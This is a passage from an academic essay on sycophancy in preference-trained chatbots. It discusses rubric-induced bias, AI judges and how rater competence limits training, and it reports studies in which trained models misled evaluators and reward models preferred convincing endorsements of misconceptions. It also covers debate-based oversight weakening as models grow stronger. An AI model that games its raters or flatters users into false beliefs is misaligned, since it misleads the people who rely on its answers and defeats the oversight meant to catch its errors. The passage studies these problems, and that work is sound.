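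Rubrics can introduce a bias too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values from a list of 3,602, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, because they might lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model on rubrics that stressed these values and on matching rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that stressed the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had looked for the values most likely to cause it, and rubrics based on randomly chosen values raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others.

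The more serious drawback is that one AI judge often replaces thousands of people. Individual people's mistakes partly cancel out, but a single judge that misreads a kind of question will probably make the same mistake throughout the training data.

### Three senses of degree

Suppose that better raters, evidence and aids do raise competence. Whether this makes the trained model less indifferent depends on what one is measuring.

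The simplest measure of indifference is how often the model's answers go against the reasons, and more competent raters clearly reduce it. In the constructed example from the mathematics of selection, raters recognised unsupported answers on 80 per cent of prompts. Raising that to 95 per cent, with the example's other numbers unchanged, would cut the share of unsupported answers from 19.2 to 15.0 per cent at β = 1 and from 15.8 to 4.5 per cent at β = 4. Better raters therefore matter most where optimisation pressure is strong, because strong pressure amplifies the effect of their remaining mistakes.

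An overall rate doesn't show how much a single model can vary by subject. If nurses rate a model's medical answers and Chatbot Arena's visitors rate its advice about quarrels, it may learn to warn the man about his kidneys and to tell the next user that his wife was in the wrong. The argument from Shea's account of function led to a similar conclusion, that one has to assess each trained habit separately. The man with the sore back can't easily tell how good the raters were on his kind of question, since the chatbot will probably sound equally confident about medicine and quarrels.

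The most contested sense is that indifference itself might come in degrees. Klenk's criterion is all or nothing, but he tentatively suggests applying it by asking whether the influencer would have chosen the same means across a range of circumstances, and that range can be wide or narrow. Two annotators might both prefer the answer that explains the danger to the man's kidneys, but one would switch to a slightly smoother answer without the explanation, while the other would switch only if the explanation were almost unreadable. Reasons help explain both annotators' choices, but they explain much more of the second one's.

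A trained model's indifference to reasons is a matter of degree. If a good explanation adds 1 point to an answer's score and charm can add at most half a point, the explanation always outweighs charm. If charm can add 2 points, the explanation outweighs it only when charm adds less than 1. One could set a threshold of responsiveness and call any model below it indifferent, but better raters would make a model more responsive whether or not it crossed that threshold.

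### Following perfect raters into error

Defenders of the divergence view can reject all of this. On their view, a model that follows approval is indifferent to reasons even if its raters never make a mistake, because it would repeat their mistakes if they made any. Better raters would change the model's answers but not what it responds to. The counterfactual test is to hold the reasons fixed, change the raters' errors, and see whether the model's answers change. This seems to settle the matter, since a model that tracks reasons only indirectly fails the test no matter how good its record is.

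If failing that test were enough for indifference, though, almost everything would be indifferent. A radio-controlled clock sets itself by a signal from an atomic clock and would show the wrong time if the signal were wrong, yet it keeps better time than most wristwatches. Anyone who knows about ibuprofen only from a doctor would fail the test too. A defender of the divergence view can reply, as in the case of the pupil and her teacher, that people have other ways of finding out they are wrong. But that is an objection to the model's lack of other sources of correction, which is a matter of degree, and not to its following its raters.

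If raters never erred, the counterfactual test would seem to be of no use to the man asking about ibuprofen, since every answer he got would be the one the reasons favour. The test is useful mainly because nobody can certify that raters will never err. Asking the raters wouldn't settle it, because a mistake that everyone shares looks exactly like a correct judgement. The test shows what would happen on a question where the raters are wrong and nobody has noticed yet.

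The size of the change that would lead raters into error also matters. Suppose raters prefer the better-supported answer 95 per cent of the time on one question and 55 per cent of the time on another. A model trained without limit on either preference would give the right answer every time. But a shared bias toward the worse-supported answer that changed 6 choices in every 100 would lower the first preference to 89 per cent and the second to 49, reversing the second. So even raters who prefer the right answer more often than not on every question can leave a model more or less exposed to error.

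Perfection is also hard to achieve. Lang and colleagues show that looking good and being good coincide if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons flawlessly about its surroundings, even if she never sees the results, but they call this case unrealistic. And raters who judge perfectly whether advice is correct may still not reward explaining it, so Klenk's charge of indifference would still apply. If they also reward answers for showing the reader his own reasons, the charge has little support, and the mere possibility of bad raters doesn't seem enough to restore it.

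### Reynolds's routes of correction

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, bases a philosophical account on the idea that a model may have more or fewer sources of correction. He considers what he calls an arrangement, meaning the model together with whatever records, tools and reviewers can affect its answers on a given task. On his account, an answer is answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

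A model can be answerable to reasons through past corrections or present ones. Training passes on the effects of past corrections, such as rewritten textbooks and marked-down answers. These can strongly support a model's answers, but once training ends, it can't add new facts. If regulators discovered next month that another common painkiller was dangerous with lisinopril, a model without access to current records would go on recommending it, however good its raters had been. Preference training with perfect raters would therefore leave a model correct only about the reasons as they stood when the rating stopped.

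To detect and repair fresh errors, an arrangement needs five things. Applied to preference training, while it lasts, they would be as follows:

1. The relevant facts must reach the rater, as the danger to the kidneys does if she can open the leaflet.
2. She must be able to notice that an answer conflicts with them.
3. Her judgement must not simply repeat the model's own error, as that of an AI judge built from the same model might.
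4. Her verdict must be specific enough to guide a change, which a bare preference for one answer hardly is and a rubric mark for "mentions the interaction" is.
5. Training must then change the answers for the better.

Each of these features comes in degrees, and Reynolds declines to combine them into a single score. He ranks one arrangement above another only if it does at least as well on every feature and better on some. A move from paid annotators to AI judges might improve the first feature and worsen the third, in which case his account does not rank the two. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether a new way of rating has made a chatbot less indifferent, but leaving them unranked seems more honest than averaging features that fail in different ways.

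Reynolds also predicts that feedback from human preferences "should improve conversational fit before it improves answerability", and that gains in truth should be concentrated where raters have evidence about the facts. The reading experiments broadly fit this prediction, since accuracy rose only after Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model access to the story.

However, these experiments came before the theory, and the same pattern follows from a simpler rule that raters can teach only what they have the information to judge. Reynolds accepts that rival explanations like this one can match many of his predictions. He proposes comparing them with his theory on new combinations of tasks and sources of correction that researchers choose in advance. One proposed experiment would give a medical system either a search tool or a measuring tool and check whether each tool improves answers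 only to the questions that need it. He reports no results from real systems.

Reynolds describes sycophancy as accurate tracking of the wrong target, since the model follows the facts about what raters like. He wants to give the model a missing route to the facts instead of "a better attitude." Indifference could then shrink even if the raters did not improve, for instance if the chatbot looked up lisinopril in a medicines database before answering. But Reynolds is concerned with truth, and an answer can respond to every relevant fact without telling the man why he should accept it. Klenk's question about the purpose behind the answer would still be open.

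### Raters who stay the same while models improve

A rater's competence depends on the task, and the task gets harder as models write more convincing answers. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators on the reading task made more mistakes after the model was trained than before, although they had not become worse at reading.

Sharma and colleagues found the same weakness by varying the difficulty. They collected 266 misconceptions and gave crowdworkers, who had no internet access, a choice between an answer that corrected the misconception with an explanation and one that convincingly endorsed it. For each misconception, the researchers had a model write 4,096 endorsements and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model behind Claude 2 showed a similar decline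 and scored the endorsement higher for almost half of the hardest ones. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the endorsement higher 95 per cent of the time. Explanations, or at least longer answers, evidently raised its scores, but a fluent explanation of something false could also score well.

The effect on training could be large. In the constructed example, stronger models might mean that raters detect unsupported answers on only 60 per cent of prompts, down from 80. The share of unsupported answers under unlimited pressure would then double from 20 to 40 per cent, more than the untrained model's 30.

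Aids to raters might keep pace with the models being judged, since the systems that write critiques and argue in debates improve as well. Engels and colleagues tested this in 2025 with four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate had the highest success rate of the methods tested at a given gap in strength, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. A developer who keeps the same raters and aids from one generation of models to the next should therefore expect more divergence cases, even if the raters judge as well as before.
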